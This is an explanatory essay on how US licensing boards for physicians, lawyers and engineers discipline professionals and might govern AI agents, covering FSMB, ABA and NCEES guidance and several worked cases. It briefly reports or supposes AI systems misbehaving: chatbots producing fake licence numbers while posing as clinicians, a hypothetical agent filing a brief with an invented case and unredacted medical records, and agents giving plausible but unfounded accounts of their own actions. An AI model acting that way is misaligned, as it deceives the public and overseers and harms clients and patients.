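# Professional licensing bodies and the governance of AI agents

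## What a professional licence is and how it holds people to account

A professional licence is legal permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. People earn it by meeting set requirements, usually a degree, supervised experience and an examination, and they can lose it by working badly. In the United States, the states grant these licences. A state statute called the practice act defines the work reserved for a profession. A board, the public body that licenses and disciplines the profession, enforces the statute. For lawyers, the state supreme court usually takes the board's place. The US Supreme Court settled the states' power to require licences in 1889, when it upheld West Virginia's requirement that physicians hold one (*Dent v. West Virginia*).

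Physicians, lawyers and engineers now use AI systems for part of their work, and some of those systems complete whole tasks without anyone approving each step. Legislatures designed licensing boards to judge people, who have a name, training and a livelihood to lose. How far boards can govern software that acts on its own depends on what a licence does, who can revoke it, and on what grounds.

### Licence, certification and registration

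Two questions separate a licence from its weaker relatives. May only holders use the title? May only holders do the work? The National Governors Association, in *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), gives these answers:

| | Only holders may use the title | Only holders may do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Certification | Yes | No |
| Registration | No | Yes |

To register, a worker only has to give the state a name, an address and a description of services, and does not have to prove any training.

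A licence, unlike a certificate, gives legal permission to practise. A licensed surgeon may operate whether or not the American Board of Surgery has certified him, as the National Registry of EMTs explains in *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure*. The American Board of Surgery is a private body with none of the powers of a state board. States use the labels loosely, though. A "certified nurse aide" must have the certificate before starting work in a nursing facility, so that certificate is effectively a licence. Rules for the same occupation also vary by state. Massage therapists need a licence in 45 states, according to Hoober (2026), in *Licensure, Certification, and Registration in the Massage Therapy Profession*, testimony to the Vermont legislature. California offers them voluntary certification, Vermont requires registration, and Kansas, Minnesota and Wyoming require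 nothing.

Someone who loses a state certificate loses the title but may carry on working, while someone who loses a licence has to stop practising. Because losing a licence is so serious, and because licensing also keeps competitors out, as economists have long complained, some states have written down when licensing is justified. Nebraska's code, which the National Governors Association quotes, sets four conditions: the work could seriously harm the public, practitioners are highly independent and hard to supervise, the reserved work has a clear boundary, and it does not consist mostly of things that anyone may do.

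Nebraska's legislators wrote these conditions for people, but they are worth applying to software too. An AI system that acts faster than anyone can monitor is about as independent as a practitioner can be, which is an argument for licensing it. A general-purpose chatbot that handles a rash, a lease and a tax return in one conversation has no clear scope of practice, which is an argument against licensing it.

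### One complaint, from intake to public record

Suppose a physician in Texas prescribes a blood thinner at the dose an AI system suggested, which is twice the right dose, and the patient ends up in hospital. The patient complains to the Texas Medical Board, which receives about 9,000 complaints a year and asks each complainant for the practitioner's full name and practice address.

Staff first check whether the board licenses the person and whether the alleged conduct would breach the state's Medical Practice Act. The physician meets both conditions, but the board has no authority over the software company, the hospital or the insurer. Staff then have 45 days for a first review, during which they may contact both sides. A case about medical care goes to a physician-investigator, and if nothing in it would amount to a breach, the board does not open an investigation.

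If the case goes on, the board tells the physician what the allegation is, asks for a response, and can subpoena records from hospitals and pharmacies. Experts certified in the same or a similar specialty then judge whether the treatment met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same situation. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, to which the state boards belong, adopted a policy on AI titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a reason for doing so. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even when the patient does well.

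A physician whose care fell short normally has an informal conference with two representatives of the board, one a physician and one a member of the public. The panel may offer an agreed order, which can require more training or a monitor who reads the physician's charts, ban certain procedures, or impose a fine or public reprimand. About 90 percent of the Texas board's disciplinary actions end through informal processes of this kind. A physician who refuses the offer goes before an administrative law judge at a separate state office. The judge proposes a decision, the board issues the final order, and the physician can appeal to a court. The board can revoke a licence only through this formal process, unless the physician agrees to give it up. If a physician poses a continuing threat, the board can suspend the licence at once, without notice, and hold the full hearing afterwards.

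The Texas board then publishes the order in a news release and on the physician's online profile, and reports serious sanctions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. The FSMB keeps its own database and, according to its *About Physician Discipline*, takes no more than 24 hours to alert every other state where the physician holds a licence. Without that alert, a disciplined physician could move to another state and keep practising. Details vary by state, but the nine steps in the FSMB's *Information For Consumers* run in much the same order.

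None of this compensates the patient, who has to sue separately for malpractice. Insurers sometimes settle these suits without anyone establishing fault, so a settlement does not prove that the physician breached the practice act. Some boards do open an investigation once a physician has had enough settlements.

Few complaints lead to a sanction. The Medical Board of California's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) records 9,707 complaints, 1,013 new investigations and 445 referrals to the state's Attorney General in a year. That is roughly one investigation for every ten complaints and one referral for every twenty, though some cases run over from one year to the next. Staff closed 1,586 complaints because they were outside the board's jurisdiction and another 1,439 because the complainant never responded. The numbers fall even faster for lawyers. The Washington State Bar Association's *2025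 Snapshot > WSBA Discipline System Annual Report* (2026) records 2,228 new grievances and 46 disciplinary actions, seven of them disbarments, in a state with 41,375 licensed lawyers.

These ratios do not prove that regulators are lax, since many people complain about a bad result or an unreturned phone call. They do mean that much of the system's effect has to come from professionals who are never disciplined but know they could be. David Atkins, who defended lawyers in disciplinary cases for 35 years, describes deterrence as one of the purposes of discipline in The Practice's *After the Complaint* (2026). An AI system has no licence to lose, so the deterrent has to act on some person or company behind it.

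### Who regulates whom

| Profession | Grants and takes away licences | Links the state regulators | Only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | State medical boards | Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) | American Medical Association (AMA) |
| Law | State supreme courts, through bar disciplinary offices | National Organization of Bar Counsel | American Bar Association (ABA) |
| Engineering | State engineering boards | National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) | National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) |

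Medical boards consist mostly of volunteer physicians, with some members of the public, and in most cases the governor appoints them. California's has eight physicians and seven public members. Physicians pay for their own regulation, and licence renewals brought in 79 percent of the California board's revenue in 2024–25. Some boards hold all the powers of licensing and discipline, while others, like Utah's, sit inside a larger state agency and only advise it, an arrangement that the FSMB's *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* also describes. A medical licence covers medicine in general, whatever the holder's specialty, so a board controls a physician who takes on unfamiliar work mainly by punishing bad results afterwards.

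The FSMB verifies credentials, keeps the disciplinary database, helps run the national licensing examination and writes policies that its members may adopt or reject, but it does not license anyone. JD Supra noted that the FSMB's 2024 AI policy is not binding and that authority over physicians stays with the member boards.

For lawyers, the state's highest court has final authority over discipline, but states house the investigators in different places. Colorado keeps them inside its supreme court. Mississippi and more than 20 other states house them in the bar association, while Massachusetts has independent bodies under the court's supervision. Washington's supreme court has delegated much of the work to the bar by court rule. The State Bar of California is an arm of the state's supreme court and brings its cases before a specialised State Bar Court. Its investigations normally stay confidential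 until it files charges there, and a warning letter does not count as discipline, so clients may never learn of a lawyer's less serious lapses.

Engineering boards followed the same pattern a little later. Wyoming passed the first engineering licence law in 1907, and by 1950 every state had one. Governors appoint the board members. The boards make up NCEES, which approved a model law in 1932 and writes the examinations that every board has used since 1984. Like the FSMB, NCEES can make the states' rules more alike but cannot discipline licensees.

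The AMA, the ABA and the NSPE are professional associations that write policy and ethics advice for their professions. Newspapers often confuse them with regulators, understandably, because their advice sometimes becomes law. Most states base their rules for lawyers on the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, but an ABA rule binds a lawyer only once a court has adopted it. The ABA also reviews state discipline systems when invited and gives its recommendations in confidence to the state's highest court (American Bar Association, *Lawyer and Judicial Discipline System Consultations*). The court may ignore them. Similarly, an AMA statement on AI can influence what physicians regard as careful practice, but no physician can lose a licence solely for breaching it.

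### What makes an AI system an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person approving each action. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts agents, which it calls "autopilots", with "copilots", which produce content on request. Agents receive a goal, plan how to reach it, and use tools such as web browsers and spreadsheets.

The useful measure for a regulator is how closely the person is involved in the decision. Sherman (2026), an FSMB staff lawyer giving his own views, distinguishes three degrees of involvement in his slides *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*.

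An administrative tool does clerical work. In medicine it transcribes a consultation, and in law it might enter filing deadlines in a lawyer's calendar. The professional is still accountable for the result. Errors in a transcript become errors in the medical record, and medical boards based 6 percent of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 on poor records.

A decision-support system makes suggestions, and a person decides what to do with them. For example, a program marks a suspicious spot on a scan and a radiologist makes the diagnosis, or a program drafts a brief and a lawyer checks, corrects and signs it.

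Autonomous systems take actions themselves. For example, UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in December 2025, adjusts patients' insulin doses and orders laboratory tests between visits, within limits that a clinician has set. A legal counterpart might be an agent that a tenant tells to fight an eviction. It would write the answer, file it with the court and accept the landlord's settlement offer without a lawyer reading any of the documents.

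The same model can be used at any of the three degrees, so the label describes the use rather than the software. The boundaries between the degrees are also blurred. UpDoc's clinician approves a range of doses in advance, but not each individual dose. A lawyer who signs fifty AI-drafted letters an hour is formally using decision support, but in practice the AI is close to an agent.

Under the FSMB's 2024 policy, a board should scrutinize the physician more closely as a tool's function comes closer to the practice of medicine. That works for administrative tools and decision support, where the physician makes a choice that a board can examine. It works poorly for autonomous systems, where Sherman concedes that the existing analysis "starts to strain".

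### Four ways licensing could reach an agent

The law still reserves most of the same acts for licensed professionals. Lovén (2026) observes in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that a physician must still prescribe, a lawyer must appear in court and an engineer must sign off on a bridge, even as AI produces more and more of the work they approve. Licensing law offers four points at which a state could regulate an AI agent.

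A board can hold a professional who uses an agent responsible for what the agent does. The FSMB takes this position, holding that boards regulate physicians and not their tools. This approach needs no new statute, but it works only when a licensed professional is using the agent, and the tenant in the eviction case has no such professional.

The ban on unauthorized practice makes it unlawful to do reserved work without a licence. Software has no licence, so a state can take action against the operator, the company that offers the system to the public. Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI in May 2026 to stop its companion bots from posing as licensed clinicians, after test bots had produced fake licence numbers on request. Such a ban can remove a bad agent from the market, but it doesn't set a standard that a good one could meet.

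A state could license an AI agent or its operator. It could test the agent, set limits on what it may do, and withdraw permission if it does harm. Arizona offers a precedent for licensing organisations. It lets people who are not lawyers own firms that sell legal services, known as alternative business structures. The State Bar of Arizona's *Concerns About a Lawyer, ABS, or LP?* explains that these firms must follow the same ethical rules as lawyers and face formal proceedings for breaking them. Licensing the software would go further, and Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence.

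A state could require the people who design an AI agent to hold a licence, as it does for people who design bridges. A licensing board could then discipline, by name, the engineer who approved an unsafe agent for release, even before anyone had used it.

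## Responsibility for delegated work in medicine and law

Medical boards and bar regulators have mostly held licence holders responsible for the AI tools they use. A lawyer who files a brief written by an AI system is as responsible for it as for one written by a clerk. The rule is easy to state, and it gives the patient or client a named person to complain about. It works less well for AI agents, because an agent may act before the licensed user reviews its work.

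### What the FSMB and the AMA expect of physicians

The FSMB's April 2024 policy goes back to a symposium that the federation held with a law firm in November 2019. A task force that met afterwards concluded that AI was a tool of medical practice and that policy should start with the physicians who choose to use it. The FSMB kept to that view in 2024, writing that physicians are "ultimately responsible" for their use of AI and should answer for any harm that occurs.

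Before using an AI tool, physicians should find out how it was designed, what data it was trained on and how reliable its output is. They should also tell the patient about it and get consent. Afterwards, they should check any notes it wrote and record what they did with its advice. A physician who rejects a recommendation should document why, and the reason should normally be that following it would have fallen below the standard of care. Following a recommendation without a reason may also be a breach.

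The FSMB does not want boards to ban models just because they are too complex for anyone to trace how they reach a recommendation. It still expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its answer and to explain why acting on it met the standard of care. A cardiologist can explain why a dose suits a patient, but interpreting the model is harder because a cardiologist knows no more than anyone else about what goes on inside it.

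Under the FSMB policy, a physician who fails to apply human judgement to "any output of AI" violates a professional duty. That is a fair requirement when a program suggests a diagnosis, but it is hard to apply to an agent that looks after a patient between visits. Such an agent might take dozens of actions a week, and a clinic buys it so that nobody has to consider each one. The FSMB anticipated part of this problem. It advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine, so that they keep oversight of everyone who provides care, "human or otherwise", and it wanted developers to build tools that boards can audit. It also warned boards against trying to regulate things outside their purview.

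The federation set up a working group on AI in May 2026. According to the FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the group will write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, focusing mainly on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. It will also study AI services that companies sell directly to patients, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a state waives named rules for chosen firms for a limited time. The announcement gave no date for the report. State boards will be free to ignore the group's recommendations, as they are with the 2024 policy.

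At the AMA's annual meeting in June 2026, delegates voted to lobby for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI in healthcare, including systems that diagnose or prescribe (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The laws would require these systems to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and to have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. The systems would also be subject to rules on liability and documentation. The AMA opposed letting insurers use them in place of a physician's review when deciding coverage.

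"At the direction of the treating physician" could cover very different degrees of supervision. A physician who approves each prescription is directing the tool, and so, arguably, is one who switches it on and sees the patient again in three months. In October, the AMA published a framework for governing AI agents, based on the principle that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). In November, the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announced a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. The two positions are compatible if agents can take on more work as the evidence for them improves, but always under a physician who is responsible for what they do. Physicians' obvious interest in this arrangement is not an argument against it, but it is a reason to examine how well it works.

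### Statutes that require a clinician's review

Some legislatures have turned the advice into law. Texas did so in 2025 with Senate Bill 1188 (AMA, *State Legislative Activity*, 2025), which lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or a course of treatment if they tell their patients, stay within the scope of their licence, break no other law on AI, and review all records the AI creates to the Texas Medical Board's standard for medical records. This makes the board's job easier, because checking whether a physician reviewed a record is simpler than judging whether the treatment met the standard of care, and may not need experts. The conditions suit a program that makes recommendations and writes notes, but they do not address one that changes a prescription by itself.

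Illinois took a harder line on psychotherapy, also in 2025. Licensed therapists there may use AI to prepare notes and client records. They may use it to produce a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves the plan, and they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients at all. The legislators accepted review as a safeguard for documents but not for conversations, probably because a therapist who reads a transcript does so after the client has already heard what the software said. The same reasoning applies to any agent that acts before anyone reviews its work. The Illinois act does not cover physicians.

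The *Mississippi Medical Judgment Protection Act* (2026), a bill that came before the Mississippi Legislature, would require a licensed clinician to accept or reject every AI-suggested diagnosis, order or note electronically before it became final. The system would log who did so and when. The bill would prohibit software from putting orders into a patient's chart without that step. A clinician who broke the rules would be guilty of unprofessional conduct or substandard care, so the existing boards could discipline them in the ordinary way. The bill would allow autonomous systems only in a pilot programme that the state health department certifies as protecting patients at least as well.

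The weakness of the Mississippi approach is that a clinician could accept two hundred AI suggestions without reading them and still leave a complete log of approvals. Under the bill, a clinic would be in substantial compliance once it had turned on the sign-off and logging features for all its AI tools, provided that physicians also reviewed any denials of coverage.

Texas restricts the use of AI by insurers more tightly than by physicians. Under another 2025 law, Senate Bill 815, companies that review claims may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. In Arizona, insurers' medical directors must personally review every denial on grounds of medical necessity, using their own judgement. An insurer's reviewer may not rely on an AI recommendation to refuse treatment, although a physician may rely on one and sign it. Legislators evidently think that a physician's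 signature protects patients best when the physician has no financial reason to refuse treatment.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512, duty by duty

The main text for lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It applies the existing Model Rules to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content on request. The opinion is advisory, but state bars have relied on it heavily.

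Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, the duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a particular AI tool can and cannot do, and to keep that understanding up to date. How much they must check the tool's work depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts, comparing them with the summaries, and finding the summaries accurate. But lawyers may not leave it to AI alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim. This is the most important rule in the opinion for agents, because people would like to delegate work such as negotiating small claims.

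The committee worried that tools that learn from user input could reveal one client's facts in an answer to someone else, such as a colleague at the same firm who is working for a competitor. A lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into such a tool, and boilerplate consent in the engagement letter is not enough. This advice assumes that the lawyer decides what to enter. An agent with access to a firm's email and document store retrieves what it needs on its own, so a lawyer has to settle confidentiality when granting access.

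Lawyers must disclose their use of AI to a client who asks or whose engagement terms require it. They must also consult the client when the AI's output will influence a significant decision, such as an assessment of how a case is likely to end. They do not have to tell clients about every use of AI.

The duty of candour forbids lawyers to mislead a court. Before filing anything, they must check AI output for invented cases, misread authorities and misleading arguments. They must also correct any error that has already reached the court. Courts had been sanctioning lawyers for invented citations for more than a year when the opinion appeared.

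Lawyers who manage a firm must supervise its use of AI by setting clear policies, training lawyers and staff, and making sure they follow the policies. For outside suppliers, the committee drew on its earlier advice about outsourcing, under which a firm checks a supplier's credentials, security and confidentiality terms before sending it any work.

A lawyer who charges by the hour and spends fifteen minutes instructing an AI system may bill for those fifteen minutes and for the time spent reviewing the result, but not for the hours the system saved. A flat fee can become unreasonable if AI does most of the work. If an agent works all night, an hourly lawyer can bill only for setting it up and checking what it did. Hourly lawyers therefore have a financial reason to check thoroughly, while lawyers on flat fees have a financial reason to check less.

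### Bar opinions and rules on agents

State bars began to write about agents in 2026. The Alabama State Bar followed the ABA most closely. Its Formal Opinion 2026-01 creates no new duties, and its *Artificial Intelligence Use* presents AI as a new setting for existing obligations, which are the same for solo practitioners and large firms despite their different resources. The opinion also covers agents, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

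Oregon's bar addressed the narrower subject of agents that deal with potential clients when they first contact a firm. Such an agent might guarantee someone a result, which no lawyer may do. Formal Opinion 2026-208 puts the problem under Rule 5.3, on supervising help from people who are not lawyers. But *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), on the Washington bar's blog NWSidebar, explains that the lawyer's duty is to supervise the company that provides the agent. The opinion does not treat the agent as an assistant. This is sensible because a lawyer can question a company, write terms into its contract and end the contract. However, a sole practitioner with one subscription has to supervise a company that may have thousands of customers and no reason to negotiate with any of them.

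California is considering adding AI guidance to its binding rules for lawyers. In August 2025 the state supreme court directed the State Bar to consider writing its 2023 AI guidance into the Rules of Professional Conduct, and to consider what further guidance AI agents called for, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*. The bar's ethics committee approved draft amendments to six rules on March 13, 2026. Butler (2026) lists them in *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice*, and they cover the same duties as Opinion 512 except for fees. The draft does not mention agents, which a commentator criticised in the Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*.

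Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* reports that the bar dealt with agents in separate guidance, which replaced the 2023 version. Under this guidance, lawyers must understand how much autonomy a system has, when it may act, which data it can reach and what safeguards it needs. In a public comment to the committee, Morris (2026) defended keeping such detail out of the rules because products and terms change, while the duties of competence and supervision do not. He is right that a 2026 definition of "agent" might seem outdated in 2030, but without such detail the binding text gives lawyers no specific direction, and guidance is a weaker basis for discipline than a rule. Other states are following the issue. In July, the agenda of the Colorado Supreme Court's rules committee included a report on AI amendments elsewhere and another on proposed changes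 to the ABA's Model Rules (Colorado Supreme Court, 2026).

California's questions are about what an AI is permitted to do, whereas most of Opinion 512 is about AI output. *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (National Law Review, 2026) similarly argues that once AI can act, a lawyer has to control what it may do as well as check what it wrote.

### Why the licence holder should answer

Behind all these documents lies roughly the same argument:

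1. The professional chose to use the tool.
2. The professional could have checked its work.
3. A board can punish the professional.
4. So the professional should be responsible for what the tool does.

A solo lawyer who buys a subscription chooses to use the tool, but a physician whose hospital has built it into its records system has less choice. The FSMB recognises that hospitals and insurers often select the tools, and asks these institutions to train physicians and show them performance reports, but medical boards have no authority over a hospital's software purchases. Physicians may also become less free to decline AI, since the FSMB warns that a physician who underestimates it may fail to practise to the full extent of their licence.

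Whether a professional could have checked an agent's work depends on time and expertise. Research suggests that people often miss AI errors, and even a perfect checker who reviewed everything an agent did would give up most of the time it saves.

The premise that a board can punish the professional is plainly true and is a large part of the argument's appeal. But punishment deters people when they could have acted differently, so this premise needs the other two. The argument also depends on nobody else being better placed to prevent the harm, and the operator often is, because it sees failures across all its customers while a physician sees only a few.

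"Responsible" can also mean answerable for the supervision or answerable for the result. Under Model Rule 5.3, a lawyer who supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to see that the assistant's conduct fits the lawyer's own obligations. The lawyer answers for the assistant's misconduct itself only after ordering or ratifying it, or after learning of it in time to limit the damage and doing nothing. The lawyer is therefore mostly responsible for the supervision. The FSMB's phrase about any harms that occur sounds much broader, as if the physician answered for the result however careful the supervision had been. Civil courts do hold employers liable for an employee's negligence even when the employers were blameless, but employers can insure against that liability. Nobody can insure against losing a licence, and if a board suspended careful physicians for an agent's mistakes, careful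 physicians would soon stop using agents. In practice boards judge physicians by the standard of care, which means judging how well they supervised. So when the supervision was good and the agent still did harm, nobody has breached a duty that a board enforces.

### A letter, a filing and a dose

Suppose a landlord's lawyer asks an AI system to draft a letter demanding unpaid rent. She reads it, softens a sentence and sends it, but the letter gives the tenant ten days to pay when state law requires fourteen. She chose the tool, could check the letter, and should have known or looked up the notice period. The usual reasons for holding a professional responsible for delegated work all apply, and the use of AI hardly affects the case.

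Suppose a lawyer tells an agent to prepare a reply to a motion and file it before a midnight deadline, and she does not review it first. The agent files on time, but the reply cites a case that does not exist and attaches a client's unredacted medical records. In federal court, a civil filing made through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed by her if she authorized it and her name is in the signature block. By signing, she certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry into the filing's contents. She made none, so she is responsible even without a new rule on AI.

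But her mistake was letting the agent file without her approval, a decision she made the evening before. She was asleep when it filed, so she could not have caught the error then. A disciplinary investigator who looked only at the filing would not see this. The investigator would also need to check the agent's settings, to learn whether it could have held the document for her and which folders it could open, and find out whether she had tried it on anything less important. California's guidance tells lawyers to understand these matters beforehand.

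It may still be reasonable to let an agent file some documents. If a lawyer has watched an agent produce fifty correct notices of a change of address, letting it file the next one unread is much like trusting the contract summaries in Opinion 512 after a test. The most important consideration is whether she can undo a mistake. She can withdraw the false citation in the morning, and the duty of candour requires her to correct it. A court can seal the medical records, but anyone who downloaded them overnight still has them.

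Dosing is the difficult case, and agents like UpDoc, the insulin system that Sherman describes, are already in use. A similar agent might be allowed to raise a patient's nightly insulin by two units every three days, up to forty units, as long as morning blood sugar stays high. If the patient catches a stomach bug and stops eating, the agent could raise the dose based on readings from before the illness, and the patient's blood sugar could fall to a dangerous level overnight even though every dose was within the limits.

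Physicians have delegated in this way for decades through standing orders, which are written instructions that let a nurse adjust treatment without calling the doctor. The limits in a standing order can be fairly simple because the nurse will notice, for example, that a patient is not eating and withhold the dose. A nurse who fails to notice can lose her own licence. When an agent replaces the nurse, the physician's limits remain, but there is no longer a second accountable person. Either the physician has to write limits that anticipate everything a nurse would have noticed, or the operator has to build a system that asks about those things.

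A board could examine whether the limits were reasonable for this patient, whether the physician explained what to do in case of illness, and whether anyone read the alerts. If satisfied, it would probably close the case, leaving the patient with only a lawsuit against the operator and a complaint to the Food and Drug Administration. Read literally, the FSMB's sentence about applying human judgement to any output would put the physician in breach at every dose. Read more generously, it would be satisfied by the judgement the physician applied once, in setting the limits. The federation's working group will have to choose between the two readings, because physicians who use these systems cannot now know which one their board would adopt.

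### An assistant and an agent

The duty to answer for delegated work developed around human assistants, and it relies on the ways a supervisor can deal with a person. A physician can ask a medical assistant why she recorded a certain reading and learn something from her answer. If she got it wrong, he can show her how to do it properly, and she will probably remember next time. She can tell him when a task is beyond her ability. She could also lose her job, which gives her a reason to be careful when he is not in the room.

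An agent, like a human assistant, will answer when asked why it did something, but its answer may be a plausible story with little connection to what produced the action. A licensed professional can rewrite an agent's instructions but usually cannot retrain it. A human assistant who handles difficult calls well can usually be trusted with easy ones, but an agent may draft an excellent brief and then file it in the wrong case.

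An agent has some advantages over a human assistant. It can keep a complete log, which no assistant does, and a clinic can test it on a thousand past cases before using it with patients. In principle, a board could learn far more about what an agent did on a given night than about what a nurse did. But someone has to keep the logs and hand them over, and the company that has them is usually outside the board's jurisdiction.

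Practice acts also contain rules on delegation, but legislators wrote them with people in mind. Mississippi's dental board, for example, can discipline a dentist for delegating professional responsibilities to a person who is not qualified by training, experience or licence to perform them. An AI agent is not a person, and nobody has decided what would make one qualified.

An operator can also replace an agent's underlying model overnight, leaving a physician who came to trust the agent over six months relying on a different system. A human assistant's mistakes affect one practice, while a faulty update may cause the same problem on the same morning in every practice that uses the agent. Each board will see only one complaint about one physician.

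## Responsible charge in engineering, and the unlicensed people who build AI

Physicians and lawyers may usually sign work that someone else prepared if they supervised that person and checked the result. Engineers face a stricter rule, under which they may seal a design only if they had responsible charge of it, meaning that they controlled the work while it was in progress. This rule suits AI agents rather well, because a board can examine what the engineer did both before and after the agent finished. But responsible charge matters only for work that needs a seal, and the people who build AI systems do not need one.

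### What a seal certifies

NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template that states can adapt for their own practice acts, defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. It defines engineering broadly, as work that needs an engineer's education, training and experience and could affect public health, safety or welfare. This includes the design of buildings, machines, processes and systems.

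An engineer's seal is a stamp, or its electronic equivalent, that shows the client and the building department who had responsible charge of a drawing or report. It does not guarantee that the structure will never fail. In North Carolina, an engineer who seals a drawing without having had responsible charge breaks the state board's rules even if the design is sound. The Model Law makes licences non-transferable, so an engineer cannot lend one to a colleague or, presumably, to an AI agent that stamps drawings automatically.

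States define responsible charge differently. The California Business and Professions Code requires independent control through the engineer's own initiative, skill and judgement, and excludes financial liability from the definition. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work. *Responsible Charge*, in the Oregon Administrative Rules, lists the acts that show it: choosing the method, setting quality controls, communicating with clients, reviewing designs, correcting errors and changing documents. An investigator could ask who did each of these. If an agent chose the method, set its own checks and fixed its own mistakes, an engineer who read the result and sent it to the client did only two of the six.

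North Carolina's rule used to cover only the work of an engineer's employees. In 2024 the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors removed the word "employee" and made the test whether the engineer had full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The old wording arguably excluded work by an AI agent, because an agent is not an employee. The new wording can cover that work if the engineer has the required knowledge and control.

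NSPE, the engineers' professional association, takes the strictest view. Its position statement *Responsible Charge*, which has no legal force, requires an engineer to be involved from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings that someone else has already prepared does not count as responsible charge. Read literally, this rules out the most natural way to use an AI agent, which is to give it a brief in the evening and check the finished design in the morning.

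### How the profession has applied the rule to AI

In September 2025 NSPE announced five opinions from its Board of Ethical Review, an advisory panel and not a licensing board. One of them, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer who must write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired, so the engineer uses AI for both jobs, including a drafting tool newly on the market.

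The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles and searches for copied phrasing, but gives the plans only a cursory look. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

The panel decided that the engineer had kept the report under their direction and control by checking it carefully, but was wrong to upload the client's information without permission and to leave out technical citations. It also found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. The panel compared AI to an intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, and understand the output before accepting it.

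These findings are hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which the panel quoted. If reviewing a finished document is never enough, a thorough review should not have made the report acceptable. A better explanation is that the engineer had observed the site for over a year and knew the data, so the AI mostly supplied wording. In the plans, the AI supplied layouts and specifications, which are engineering decisions. Asking who made the engineering decisions seems a more useful test than asking how long the review took.

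The opinion is also muddled about disclosure. The panel treats the AI as a contributor that the engineer should have credited, but concludes that the engineer had no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it. The panel also assumes that putting client data into open-source software is much like publishing it. That may be true of a public website, but an engineer can run open-source software on an office computer without sending the data anywhere.

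The panel had dealt with similar worries before. In a 1990 case, it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design systems, but warned that such systems could become a substitute for judgement. In a 1998 case, it found it unethical for an engineer to offer design services without any experience in the field after buying a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that anyone could design a highway by pointing and clicking. An AI agent makes it more tempting to offer such services without experience, because its drawings look more professional than anything the CD-ROM could have produced.

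In July 2025 North Carolina's engineering board approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which require an engineer who uses AI to oversee every data input and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Under the guidelines, engineers should also keep records of the inputs, processing methods and checks. The guidelines cite the state's existing rule on sealing, so the board could discipline a careless engineer under that rule.

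In August the member boards of NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at their annual meeting. Under the statement, engineers remain ultimately responsible, may not use AI to work outside their competence, and must independently check its output before using it. The statement also urges each board to write its own guidelines or rules. Progress has been slow. In October the Florida board's newsletter, FBPE (2025), described regulators as only beginning to study AI. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), sent the NCEES statement to its licensees with a letter explaining that the statement was not part of Idaho law or rule.

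Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, argues in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that people investigating a complaint should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepts full responsibility for the output. She would have firms start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence before using it for anything that needs a seal. These are her own views, but her first question is a good one for agents, since the decision to use an agent at all may be the engineer's most important one.

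### An agent designs a beam

Suppose a structural engineer asks an AI agent to design and check a steel beam for a new floor in an old warehouse. The beam spans 30 feet and carries a strip of floor 10 feet wide. The agent assumes the floor itself weighs 60 pounds per square foot. The architect's drawing labels the room "office", so the agent allows the usual 50 pounds per square foot for people and furniture.

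Designers add a safety margin by multiplying the permanent load by 1.2 and the load from use by 1.6, so each foot of beam must carry 1.2 × 600 + 1.6 × 500 = 1,520 pounds. The greatest bending moment in a beam supported at each end is wL²/8, where w is the load per foot and L is the span. Here that is 1,520 × 30² / 8 = 171,000 foot-pounds. The agent picks a standard beam that can resist about 202,000 foot-pounds, repeats the calculation and reports that the beam passes.

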